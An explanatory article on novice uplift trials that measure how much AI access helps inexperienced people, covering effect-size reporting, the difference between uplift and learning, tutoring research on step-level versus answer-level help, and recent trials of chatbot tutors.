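# Measuring AI capability by how much it helps novices carry out complex procedures

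## What a novice uplift study measures

A novice uplift study measures how much an AI system helps inexperienced people carry out a task. Researchers give some participants access to the system, withhold it from others, and compare the results. The task can be anything with a checkable outcome, from writing a program to completing a procedure in a biology laboratory. Uplift is the change in performance caused by access to the AI, relative to a stated alternative. The AI is usually a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the alternative is often ordinary web access.

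Uplift as defined above can be zero or negative, so the name is slightly misleading. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls it a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI access does not improve performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" for the same reason.

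### Who runs these studies

Much of the interest in novice uplift studies comes from the worry that an AI able to answer expert questions might let an untrained person do something dangerous that used to take years of training. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. Most worked at universities or independent research institutes, and only one worked at an AI company. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six dealt with biology and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. The median number of participants was 110, and the range was from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000.

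Developers also run such trials and act on the results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that Anthropic's internal trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety designation. The method is also used outside security. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues gave a random subset of 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools access to AI. Access raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond the apprentices' training.

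A novice is a participant with little or no experience of the procedure tested, though each study sets its own limit on experience. Zhang and colleagues accepted only people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, including philosophy graduates and people with science degrees who could program. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that evaluators explain how they applied the term "novice".

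### Arms, randomisation and validity

In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit 200 adults who have never repaired a bicycle and give each of them three hours to fix one with a broken gear cable. Everyone may use search engines, videos and websites. A randomly chosen half, the AI arm, may also consult a chatbot. The other 100 people form the control arm, called an internet-only control because they may use the internet but no AI models.

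Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for example by being more skilled with technology or more motivated to finish. Randomizing balances such traits across the arms on average, including unrecorded ones, so a difference too large for chance suggests an effect of access to the AI. Researchers then compare participants by assigned arm, counting someone in the AI arm even if they never open the chatbot. The result is the effect of offering the AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it.

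Measured uplift also depends on what the AI arm receives. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial in which that arm had the internet, several language models and some training in how to use them, so the uplift reflects the combined effect of the models and the training. Not all studies randomise every participant. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned their participants with technical backgrounds, while ten others alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order across tasks.

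Randomisation supports internal validity, which is whether the AI caused the difference. Internal validity can still fail, for instance if people in the control arm consult a chatbot on their own phones. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it claims to measure. Randomisation does not help if the claim is about repairing bicycles but the researchers mark an essay on how to repair one. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, other repairs, other working conditions and later chatbots. Strength in one kind of validity cannot make up for weakness in another.

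### One result, three figures

Suppose 10 of the 100 people in the control arm finish the repair, and 25 of the 100 in the AI arm do. The difference is 15 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm, or 25% / 10% = 2.5. The odds ratio is the odds in the AI arm divided by the odds in the control arm, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds are 25/75 in the AI arm and 10/90 in the control arm, so the odds ratio is 3.0.

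All three figures are correct, but they give quite different impressions. "Fifteen more people in every hundred" sounds modest, and is easy to reconcile with the fact that 75 people with the chatbot still failed. "Two and a half times as likely to succeed" sounds dramatic. The odds ratio sounds bigger still, and a reader can easily misread it as meaning that success became three times as likely. Someone who wanted to play the result down could instead report that failures fell from 90 to 75, a drop of one sixth.

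The gap between the figures depends on how often people succeed without the AI. In the table, the risk ratio stays fixed and the control arm's success rate changes.

| Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 75% | 45 points | 2.5 | 7.0 |

If a thousand people attempted the repair, AI access would add 15 successes in the first row, 150 in the second and 450 in the third. So a ratio quoted without the control arm's rate doesn't show how many more people succeed. Zhang and colleagues report their headline result as a ratio (novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87), whereas Brosch and colleagues report theirs in percentage points. Those two numbers alone don't show which effect is larger.

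### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Discussions of uplift tend to confuse four quantities: how well the novice performs without AI (but possibly with web access), how well the novice performs with AI, how well the AI performs by itself, and how well the novice performs after AI access ends. Three differences between these quantities matter.

| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Novice with AI, minus novice alone | Uplift |
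| Novice afterwards without AI, minus a control participant at the same point | Learning due to the AI |
| AI alone, minus novice with AI | Loss in use |

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured three of the four on the same multiple-choice exam questions. On high-school mathematics, people recruited online got 41% right by themselves. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they got 70% to 73%, depending on whether they had to try the question alone first. GPT-4o by itself got 85%. The uplift is therefore 29 to 32 points, and the loss in use is 12 to 15 points.

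The last of these figures depends heavily on the test conditions. GPT-4o scored 85% when it could answer freely, but about 50% when the researchers made it reply with a single letter, as many published tests do. People with the AI scored about 20 points above that lower figure, so measured against it there is no loss. Loss in use is always relative to elicitation, the work of getting an AI system to show what it can do. Chang and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting of the questions, so part of the loss may come from a restriction that ordinary users do not face.

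To measure learning, a study must test both groups later without the AI, because the control group has also been practising. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people play endgames of Othello, a board game with 64 squares. Players with an AI coach finished with 27.26 discs on average, against 21.52 for players without one, but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the coach. The study therefore found uplift but no sign of learning beyond what practice alone had given. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials, with 1,222 participants in all, in which people did better with AI but then did worse than the control group once they lost access to it.

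The psychologist Salomon (1990) drew this distinction in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*. He separated effects *with* a computer, which last while a person is working with it, from effects *of* it, which remain afterwards. Researchers still conflate the two. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to examine student learning. It reported a large gain in academic performance, but much of that gain was probably immediate success on the task.

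Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define these differences formally. They consider a person who makes a series of decisions, such as a doctor with a diagnostic tool. The global effect, which corresponds to uplift, compares someone who has had help every time with someone who has never had it. The skilling effect, which corresponds to learning, compares someone who had help until now and has just lost it with someone who never had it.

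They also split the global effect in two:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what help does for a person the first time they receive it. The habituation effect is what earlier use of the help adds to or takes away from that. A user may learn when to trust the tool, or may stop checking it. Two studies of the same model can therefore find different uplift only because one lasted an afternoon and the other two months. In a review of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, Wang and Baiocchi found only 51 that dealt with such changes over time.

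### Why the AI's own score is not enough

Developers constantly test AI directly with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. This is far cheaper than running a study with participants. A post published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that in early 2025 biosecurity researchers knew OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but not whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that the novice could not otherwise do.

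In a benchmark, the model receives a complete, clearly organized question. A novice may leave out an important detail or not know which question to ask, and then has to judge the reply. But a person sometimes catches the model's mistakes, so the net effect varies. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 25 points higher on average than a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, when both worked alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people using Llama. Across individual questions, the AI's accuracy when working alone had a correlation of just 0.26 or 0.27 with the improvement people got from using it.

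People using an AI can score higher or lower than the AI does alone. On questions of moral judgement, Llama alone scored 49%, people using Llama scored 72% to 74%, and people without AI scored 79%. When the AI is better at the task than the people are, people using it usually score lower than the AI alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices using models, even though the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

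GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b are old models by now, and the size of these gaps will have changed. But a benchmark still involves no users, so its score cannot give the difference between two groups of users. A chatbot also cannot do hands-on work by itself, so in the bicycle study the AI alone has no success rate, only a score on questions about bicycles.

### Describing a procedure and carrying it out

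*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from real uplift. Knowledge-based uplift is an improvement in what people can describe, such as a better plan or a more accurate protocol written with the AI's help. Real uplift means that an untrained person becomes able to perform a complex technical task competently. Most earlier work on biological risk had tested knowledge-based uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that untrained people in a laboratory are more often held back by a lack of skill than by a lack of knowledge, and much of that skill is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and struggle to put it into words.

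Explaining a procedure and carrying it out are different abilities, and a participant may have only one of them. One participant might write a flawless account of how to replace a gear cable and then strip the bolt. Another might get the bicycle working by following the chatbot step by step, yet be unable to explain any of it. A study of what people could accomplish should count the second participant as the success.

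Still, novices need both sound instructions and the skill to follow them, and a pass-or-fail result does not show which was missing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed participants' conversations from the eight-week laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

Tutoring researchers have dealt with much of this for decades, because they also study help for people who have not mastered a procedure and have had to work out which kinds of help make a difference and what to compare them with. The comparison is imperfect because a tutor is meant to teach, whereas an assistant need only get the job done. A chatbot that guided its user through repairing the bicycle without teaching them anything would be a poor tutor but could still produce a great deal of uplift.

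## How tutoring research compares answer-level and step-level help

Answer-level support is help or feedback on only the final answer or finished product, as when a tutor marks a problem after the learner has finished it. Step-level support is help or feedback on each intermediate step, as when a tutor comments on every line as the learner writes it. The best-known comparison of the two is a 2011 review by Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist who builds tutoring systems. Its averages suggest that step-level help raises test scores more than twice as much as answer-level help, although very few of the underlying experiments compared the two directly.

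### One problem, four kinds of tutor

VanLehn sorts tutoring into four categories by granularity, which is how much reasoning a learner has to do between chances to get help. His example in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* is a problem about a roller coaster that starts at rest 200 metres above the ground and drops without friction. The student has to find its speed at ground level.

At the top, all the coaster's energy comes from its height and equals mgh, where m is mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is height. At the bottom, all of it comes from motion and equals ½mv², where v is speed. Without friction these two amounts are equal, so v = √(2gh), or about 62.6 metres per second. Now suppose a student forgets the ½ and gets 44.3. (The slip is easy to make. The solution printed in VanLehn's chapter contains it.)

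With an answer-based system, the student works on paper and types in only the final number. The system marks 44.3 as wrong and may offer a hint, such as a reminder to use conservation of energy, which this student has already done. Because it has no record of the working, it can't identify the line with the mistake.

In a step-based system, the student enters each line of the solution. Andes, a physics tutor that VanLehn helped to build, turns a correct entry green and an incorrect one red, so the student would see the faulty energy formula turn red before going any further. The student could then ask for a hint about that line.

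A substep-based system can also discuss the reasoning behind a line, usually in a typed conversation. It might ask what kinetic energy depends on, then ask for the formula, before returning to the line. A human tutor can step in at any point, including when the student hesitates before writing anything, and the student can ask the tutor anything.

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes tutoring software in terms of two loops. The outer loop runs once per task and selects the next problem, while the inner loop runs once per step and can give feedback and hints. Answer-based programs have only the outer loop. Researchers call most programs with an inner loop "intelligent tutoring systems", a term that long predates today's chatbots. Andes, for example, solves physics problems with more than 350 rules.

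A step can be an action in a practical task as well as a line of mathematics. Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande (2014), in *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?*, point out that step-based tutoring systems also suit tasks such as configuring an operating system, where a step might be flipping a switch or entering a short piece of text. In the bicycle repair, a step might be threading the new cable through its housing.

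### Why help at shorter intervals might work better

In *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, a keynote talk on intelligent tutoring systems (ITS), VanLehn measures granularity by the number of inferences between interactions. An inference is a single piece of reasoning, such as concluding that energy stays constant because there is no friction.

Feedback is more useful when it covers a short chain of inferences. A student told only that the final answer, 44.3, is wrong has to check the choice of principle, both formulas, the algebra and the arithmetic, but has much less to check if told that one particular formula is wrong.

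Hints are more useful when the tutor can respond to each step. A hint prompts the student to make a few more inferences, which must be enough to reach the next point where the tutor can respond. A student who follows a hint correctly may still get stuck before the final answer, but the same hint may be enough to reach the next line.

This argument leads to VanLehn's interaction granularity hypothesis, which is that tutoring is more effective when the chain of reasoning between interactions is shorter. If so, human tutors should be the most effective. In about 20 studies of why human tutoring works, VanLehn found strong evidence only for hints and feedback, which computers can also provide. More frequent interaction therefore seemed a good explanation for human tutors' supposed superiority.

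### The 2011 review

VanLehn gives his results as effect sizes. An effect size (d) is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. If tutored students average 70 points on a test, untutored students average 65, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 69th.

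Dividing a gain by the standard deviation of the scores lets reviewers combine results from tests with different scales, but it also makes the effect size depend partly on who took part. A five-point gain is an effect size of 0.5 when students' scores have a standard deviation of ten, and 1.0 when the standard deviation is five.

The review compared each kind of tutoring with no tutoring:

| Kind of tutoring | Mean effect size | Number of effects | Share statistically reliable |
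|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 | 165 | 40% |
| Step-based | 0.76 | 28 | 68% |
| Substep-based | 0.40 | 26 | 54% |
| Human tutor | 0.79 | 10 | 80% |

"No tutoring" means instruction that covers the same content without a tutor, for instance through a textbook. In this respect it resembles an internet-only control.

The effect rises from answer-based to step-based tutoring and then levels off, whereas the hypothesis predicted a steady rise from the top of the table to the bottom. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a page from an American research centre on learning, generalizes this pattern into the principle that step-based instruction teaches as well as natural tutoring, and better than instruction with little interaction. LearnLab limits the principle to complex tasks with many steps, and to comparisons in which all students learn the same content from the same tasks.

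According to LearnLab, human tutors add so little because good instructors put the steps close enough together for most students to work out the reasoning between them. In his chapter on human tutors, VanLehn also reports that tutors rarely diagnose a student's particular misconception, and that students rarely use their freedom to ask questions. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students on an important course asked only about 3.3 non-trivial questions per hour.

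The abstract of VanLehn's review makes the plateau look slightly clearer than the data do. The effect of 0.76 it reports for intelligent tutoring systems is for step-based systems alone. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) reports an average of 0.58 across all 54 of VanLehn's comparisons, including the substep-based ones.

### Bloom's two-sigma claim

Before the review, many researchers believed human tutors were far better than this. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that tutoring raised scores by two standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. He challenged researchers to find a way of teaching groups that worked as well, and called this the two-sigma problem (sigma is the symbol for standard deviation).

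Kulik and Fletcher trace the claim to two dissertations by Bloom's students. Each compared an ordinary class with two groups that used mastery learning, in which students stay on a unit until they have mastered it. One group also had trained undergraduate tutors. Mastery learning without tutors raised scores by 1.2 standard deviations, and tutors added another 0.8. Neither dissertation tested tutoring by itself. LearnLab adds that the tutored students had to reach a higher standard before moving on, which may account for some of the 0.8.

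Bloom's evidence is compatible with VanLehn's effect size of 0.79 for human tutoring, but the two are not fully independent. One of the dissertations Bloom used is also among VanLehn's ten studies, and without it VanLehn's figure falls to 0.68. Four other reviews of human tutoring, most of them about pupils tutoring other pupils, found average effects between 0.30 and 0.60.

Some tutoring trials have found effects of about two standard deviations or more. The US Navy tested a computer tutor that trained sailors as information systems technicians. In two trials, its students outperformed students in classroom courses about twice as long by 1.97 and 3.18 standard deviations, on measures that included practical troubleshooting. But the trials had only 40 and 24 participants, and Kulik and Fletcher found no other results nearly as large among the 50 evaluations they reviewed.

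### What direct comparisons show

Each row of VanLehn's table comes largely from its own set of studies, with different subjects, students and tests. The answer-based figure matches the result of a 1991 meta-analysis of 165 studies, so the software it covers dates from 1991 or earlier. The figure is 0.76 for step-based tutoring and 0.31 for answer-based tutoring, but the difference of 0.45 is a fair comparison only if the two sets of studies are otherwise alike.

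*Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) also lists the results of experiments that compared two kinds of tutoring with each other. The table below sets these results beside the differences calculated by subtraction, so that readers can check the calculated differences.

| Comparison | By subtraction | Direct result | Number of direct effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-based minus answer-based | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2 |
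| Substep-based minus answer-based | 0.09 | 0.32 | 6 |
| Human minus answer-based | 0.48 | −0.04 | 1 |
| Substep-based minus step-based | −0.36 | 0.16 | 11 |
| Human minus step-based | 0.03 | 0.21 | 10 |
| Human minus substep-based | 0.39 | −0.12 | 5 |

Direct experiments and indirect comparisons by subtraction agree well on step-based against answer-based tutoring, but there are only two direct results, and only one was statistically reliable. The methods disagree badly on substep-based against step-based tutoring. Subtraction makes substep-based tutoring clearly worse, whereas the direct experiments have it slightly ahead, with no single result reliable. The step-level advantage is therefore plausible, but it rests much more on the proposed mechanism and on indirect comparisons than the 193 effects in the first two rows of VanLehn's table suggest.

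Kulik and Fletcher convincingly attribute the low score of substep-based systems to differences in what counted as "no tutoring" across the comparisons. Several studies of those systems used unusually demanding control groups, which read text taken from the tutor's own material or watched recordings of other students' sessions. In six such reports, the average effect was only 0.18. Where the control group had ordinary teaching, substep-based systems scored 0.63 and step-based systems 0.60.

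Both reviews include a series of seven physics experiments in which students wrote short essays on questions such as whether the earth exerts a force on the sun. When an essay missed a step in the argument or got one wrong, the student either discussed it with a human tutor by text, discussed it with one of two conversational programs, or read an explanation of the correct step. A control group only read a textbook. LearnLab reports that in the first two experiments, all four groups that got help did about equally well and beat the textbook readers by roughly one standard deviation. Conversation seems to have added little once students got an explanation of the correct step.

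In the last two experiments, the researchers replaced the commercial textbook with a text of their own, and students who only read it learned as much as everyone else. VanLehn is not sure why, but suggests the readers may have been less tired because they finished much sooner. Either way, a better text removed an advantage of one standard deviation. An internet-only control has the same problem, because its results depend on the quality of the available web pages.

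Human tutors did better in one of the seven experiments. Its students had not taken college physics, but the researchers gave them materials for people who had. LearnLab suggests that the written explanations were too advanced for these students, and that a human tutor could put them into simpler terms. This experiment is the most like a novice uplift study, whose participants often lack the background that written instructions assume, so the plateau may not hold for them.

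In another experiment that LearnLab describes, 45 students from one physics class did their homework in one of three ways. Fifteen had human tutors in the room, 15 used a step-based program, and 15 worked as usual and could consult the textbook, friends and teaching assistants. Human tutoring beat ordinary homework by 1.31 standard deviations and the program beat it by 1.01, with no reliable difference between the tutors and the program. But both taught a particular problem-solving method that the other students may never have seen, so some of the benefit could come from the method rather than from help on each step.

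The evidence for the plateau is also weaker than it looks because of small samples. Three experiments that compared Andes with a version offering dialogue had 26, 21 and 12 students. Finding no reliable difference among 12 people is very weak evidence that two systems are equally good. LearnLab also acknowledges that the studies it cites were not designed to test the plateau, and that sorting their conditions into categories can look forced.

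### Who wrote the test

Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring and looked for study features that went with large or small effects. The median effect was 0.66, and tutored students scored higher in 46 of the evaluations. The type of test was the strongest predictor of effect size. The average effect was 0.73 in the 38 evaluations that used local tests, which researchers or teachers had written to fit the course, and 0.13 in the nine that used standardised tests. The three that used both kinds averaged 0.45.

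Other differences could explain part of that gap, because most of the standardised-test results came from large school trials of a single mathematics program, Cognitive Tutor. But the gap also appears within studies. In an early evaluation of that program's predecessor, the effect size was 0.99 on local problem-solving tests and 0.36 on standardised tests. Once Kulik and Fletcher analysed each type of test separately, study features such as sample size and school subject no longer predicted the effect size.

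The right test depends on the research question. A local test is more likely to cover what the system set out to teach, and a multiple-choice exam may miss a real improvement in problem solving. But the people who write a local test may have built the system or want it to succeed. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations in which the test reused items from the teaching materials, so students seeing the questions in advance can't fully explain the gap between results on the two kinds of test. They recommend using both.

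Implementation mattered too. Four studies reported results for both good and poor implementations, with median effects of 0.44 for the good ones and −0.01 for the poor ones. In one of them, a geometry program raised scores by 0.96 standard deviations in the class of an experienced teacher and lowered them by 0.23 in the classes of two teachers new to it. The experienced teacher walked around the room giving extra help, while the others tended to treat the program as a replacement for themselves. In another, the effect was 0.01 on the first day, when technical faults delayed the program's replies by up to a minute, and 0.31 after repairs.

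Recent reviews have lowered the estimates for schools. Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, combined 77 effects from 18 studies in American schools and found an average effect size of 0.27, compared with Kulik and Fletcher's 0.44 for school pupils and VanLehn's 0.76.

Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and Charland (2025), in *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education*, reviewed 28 studies with 4,597 pupils. They found generally positive effects, but weaker ones when the comparison group used a non-intelligent tutoring system. Since that comparison is close to one between step-level and answer-level help, the weaker effects are a reason to doubt that the gap is as large as 0.45. Schaaf, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of the frequency of use of an intelligent tutoring system*,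 describe the evidence for mathematics as varied and less definitive.

### When to give help and when to withhold it

Even if step-level help is better on average, a tutor still has to decide how much of each step to reveal. Tutoring researchers call this the assistance dilemma, because too little help leaves learners stuck or practising mistakes and too much leaves them nothing to work out. Human tutors usually handle it by demonstrating the task first, then letting the learner try with hints and feedback, and removing the support as the learner improves.

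Tutors don't always judge well how much help to give. In his chapter, VanLehn reports that inexperienced tutors sometimes prompt students so much that the students make fewer errors but also learn less. Anyone who looked only at assisted performance, meaning how well a person does while help is available, would think these tutors were doing a good job. The conflict between preventing errors and helping people learn is much less of a problem for a chatbot that only has to get its user through a repair.

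An experiment with Cordillera, a physics tutoring program that talks with students in typed dialogue, tested when the program should tell students something and when it should try to get them to produce it themselves. The program made this choice at many points, at random for the first 64 students. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which improves choices by rewarding good outcomes, to find a policy that led to larger learning gains. VanLehn reports that 29 students taught under this policy learned more than the first 64, with an effect size of 0.84.

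That effect is about as large as the effect of a human tutor in the 2011 review, and it came from changing only when the program told students things and when it asked them questions. It may be an overestimate, because the groups were small and the 64 students took part earlier than the other group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, people can evidently learn much more from one system with step-level help than from another.

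Students can also use step-level help as a list of answers, even when the tutor tries to withhold them. Many systems offer a sequence of hints for each step, from a general reminder to a "bottom-out" hint that states exactly what to enter. Some students click quickly through the early hints to reach the last one, which researchers call hint abuse. Ranganathan and colleagues note that a few students explain the final hint to themselves and may still learn from it, but most just copy it.

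Refusing hints can be just as unproductive. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded ten physics undergraduates talking aloud while they used Andes for two hours. They picked out every episode that began with a wrong entry and noted what the student did next. Students who asked for help after an entry turned red tended to learn something or remember something they already knew. Those who kept retrying without a hint tended not to learn or fix the mistake.

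One student, working on a problem about a man pushing a crate, tried to define the force three times in slightly different words. The physics was fine, but Andes rejected all three attempts because it requires students to define a force with a different tool on the screen. The student never asked for the hint that might have explained this, and gave up and deleted the equation as well. Much of what the ten students learned was how to use Andes, and any study of people using an unfamiliar tool has to allow for this.

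The study was descriptive, with no control group and only one person classifying the episodes. It cannot show that asking for hints caused the learning. Students who already half understood the physics may have been better at recognising when they needed help.

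## Chatbots that give answers and chatbots that give hints

Designers chose the granularity of every tutoring system in VanLehn's classification. A general chatbot has no fixed granularity, because its user decides with each message whether to ask for the whole answer, the next step, or a check on work already done.

Participants in the bicycle study all have the same chatbot, but their sessions can belong in different categories depending on how they use it. One participant might type "how do I replace a gear cable?" and get a complete set of instructions. Another might ask only for the first step, do it, and come back for the next. A third might describe the cable she has just threaded and ask whether it sounds right, then get tired and ask for all the remaining steps at once, so her session belongs in two categories.

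The granularity of the help therefore depends on the conversation rather than the system, so a researcher has to read the transcripts to find out what kind of help someone got. Comparisons are also harder, because people who ask for one step at a time may differ from people who ask for the answer, just as the students who asked Andes for hints may already have partly understood the physics.

VanLehn's scale measures how much reasoning learners do between chances to get help, but not how much reasoning the help spares them. An answer-based tutor marks the student's answer after the student has solved the whole problem, whereas a chatbot asked for the answer solves the problem itself. Both count as answer-level support because both concern only the final answer. Older systems came closest to giving answers this way with the bottom-out hint, which gives away a single step, while an ordinary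 chatbot will give away the entire solution at the first request. VanLehn's average of 0.31 for answer-based tutoring therefore doesn't show what happens when a chatbot hands out answers.

Developers can limit what users get from a model by giving it standing instructions to offer hints instead of answers, but users still decide whether to ask for help.

### An ordinary chatbot against one that gave hints

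*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared the two designs in a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

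The trial had three groups. One practised without AI. Another used "GPT Base", which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, so a student could enter a problem and get the answer. The third used "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints designed with teachers and to withhold the answer. All three groups later took an exam on the material without AI.

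| Group | Practice, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative. If the students without AI had averaged 30 points out of 100 in practice, the other two groups would have averaged about 44 and 68.

GPT Base raised students' scores while they had it and lowered them afterwards. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to students trying to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice when it had no safeguards. This looks a lot like the hint abuse that tutoring researchers already knew about, except that students no longer had to click through the early hints. The students also don't seem to have noticed the harm. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about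 their learning.

As the public broadcaster KQED points out, students who used GPT Tutor did more than twice as well during practice as those who practised alone, but no better on the test. This is usually reported as good news because the hints largely removed the harm. It is still disappointing for a system that gives hints, compared with VanLehn's average of 0.76 for step-based tutoring.

The hint group did best during practice, which is also surprising because the other AI group could simply ask for answers. One possible reason is that GPT-4 made mistakes in mathematics, and students got no marks for copying a wrong answer, while GPT Tutor had the teachers' material. If so, part of the 127% improvement came from better information rather than from giving hints instead of answers. The trial can't separate the two effects because the chatbots differed in both respects. But it does show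 that a chatbot can withhold answers without reducing students' performance while they use it.

### When users pick their own pattern

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, posted in January 2026, studied programmers rather than pupils. The programmers were learning to use a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which maps the research in this area, lists the experiment as a randomised trial with 64 professionals and notes that the researchers observed how participants used the AI rather than assigning them a way to use it.

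A link between a pattern of use and a better score is only a correlation, since programmers who asked the AI to explain things could have been more curious, less rushed or better prepared than those who asked it to write the code. Telling other programmers to use the AI the same way might not improve their scores.

Testing whether the pattern of use itself matters requires changing it at random. A field experiment in Chile by Gallegos came close to this by giving some university students guidance on how to learn with a course chatbot while preparing for their final exam. The guidance made their conversations more like those a student might have with a tutor, raised exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations, and raised the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. Some of the gain might have appeared without the chatbot, because advice on using a chatbot to learn may also be good advice on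 how to study. Still, the experiment is better evidence than a correlation that the way people use a chatbot affects what they learn from it.

### A structured physics tutor

Kestin, Miller and colleagues went further and planned the conversation in advance. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) describes their trial in an introductory physics course for life-science students at Harvard. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the trial had 194 participants, and the team wrote instructions for each lesson so that the AI tutor would behave like an experienced instructor.

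Each student took one lesson with the tutor and another in class, in random order. The class was a demanding comparison because Kestin teaches by "active learning", in which students first work on problems together while the lecturer gives feedback, and short explanations come later. According to KQED, the tutor used the activities and feedback notes that Kestin had prepared for the class. It was also instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

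Learning gains with the tutor were roughly double those in class. The median score on the test after the lesson was 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 in class.

This is the most favourable result for an AI tutor among the trials discussed here, but also the narrowest. Students took the test straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure how much they would remember a month later. The trial compared the tutor with a class, which has to move at one pace for everyone, so part of the gain may come from working individually. The students were also given a lesson to complete with the tutor, whereas most people decide for themselves when to use a chatbot.

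### Three trials of AI tutors in 2026

Three larger trials tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching for weeks or months, in junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone, middle schools in Tennessee and courses at the University of Maryland. One found a clear gain, one a small gain and one a loss.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khanmigo, with Khan Academy exercises | A GPT-4o study assistant |
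| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Who started its use | The teacher, in lessons | The student, during set practice time | The student, at any time |
| Dose | About 15 hours with the AI | About 30 minutes of practice a week, with 1.7 chats | About 15% of students used it at all |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial lessons, often with other software | Courses without the assistant |
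| Outcome | Test written for the curriculum | Standardised test | Final course grade |
| Effect (d) | +0.26 | +0.06 per school year | −0.37 within the same course, −0.29 overall |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial in Sierra Leone, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. In those lessons, teachers introduced the topic, wrote the opening prompts, put students in pairs at a shared device, and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training can't explain the difference between the groups.

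Students there seldom tried to get the answers. Only 5.0% of the conversation, by volume, was mainly about seeking direct answers, and just 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. More than three quarters of its messages contained guiding questions. Another Gemini model classified the transcripts to produce these figures. The teachers had written the opening prompts, so the figures reflect a well-organised lesson more than what students do on their own.

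Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote the test and scored it without knowing which students had used Gemini. The gain of 0.26 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were better at mathematics at the start gained more.

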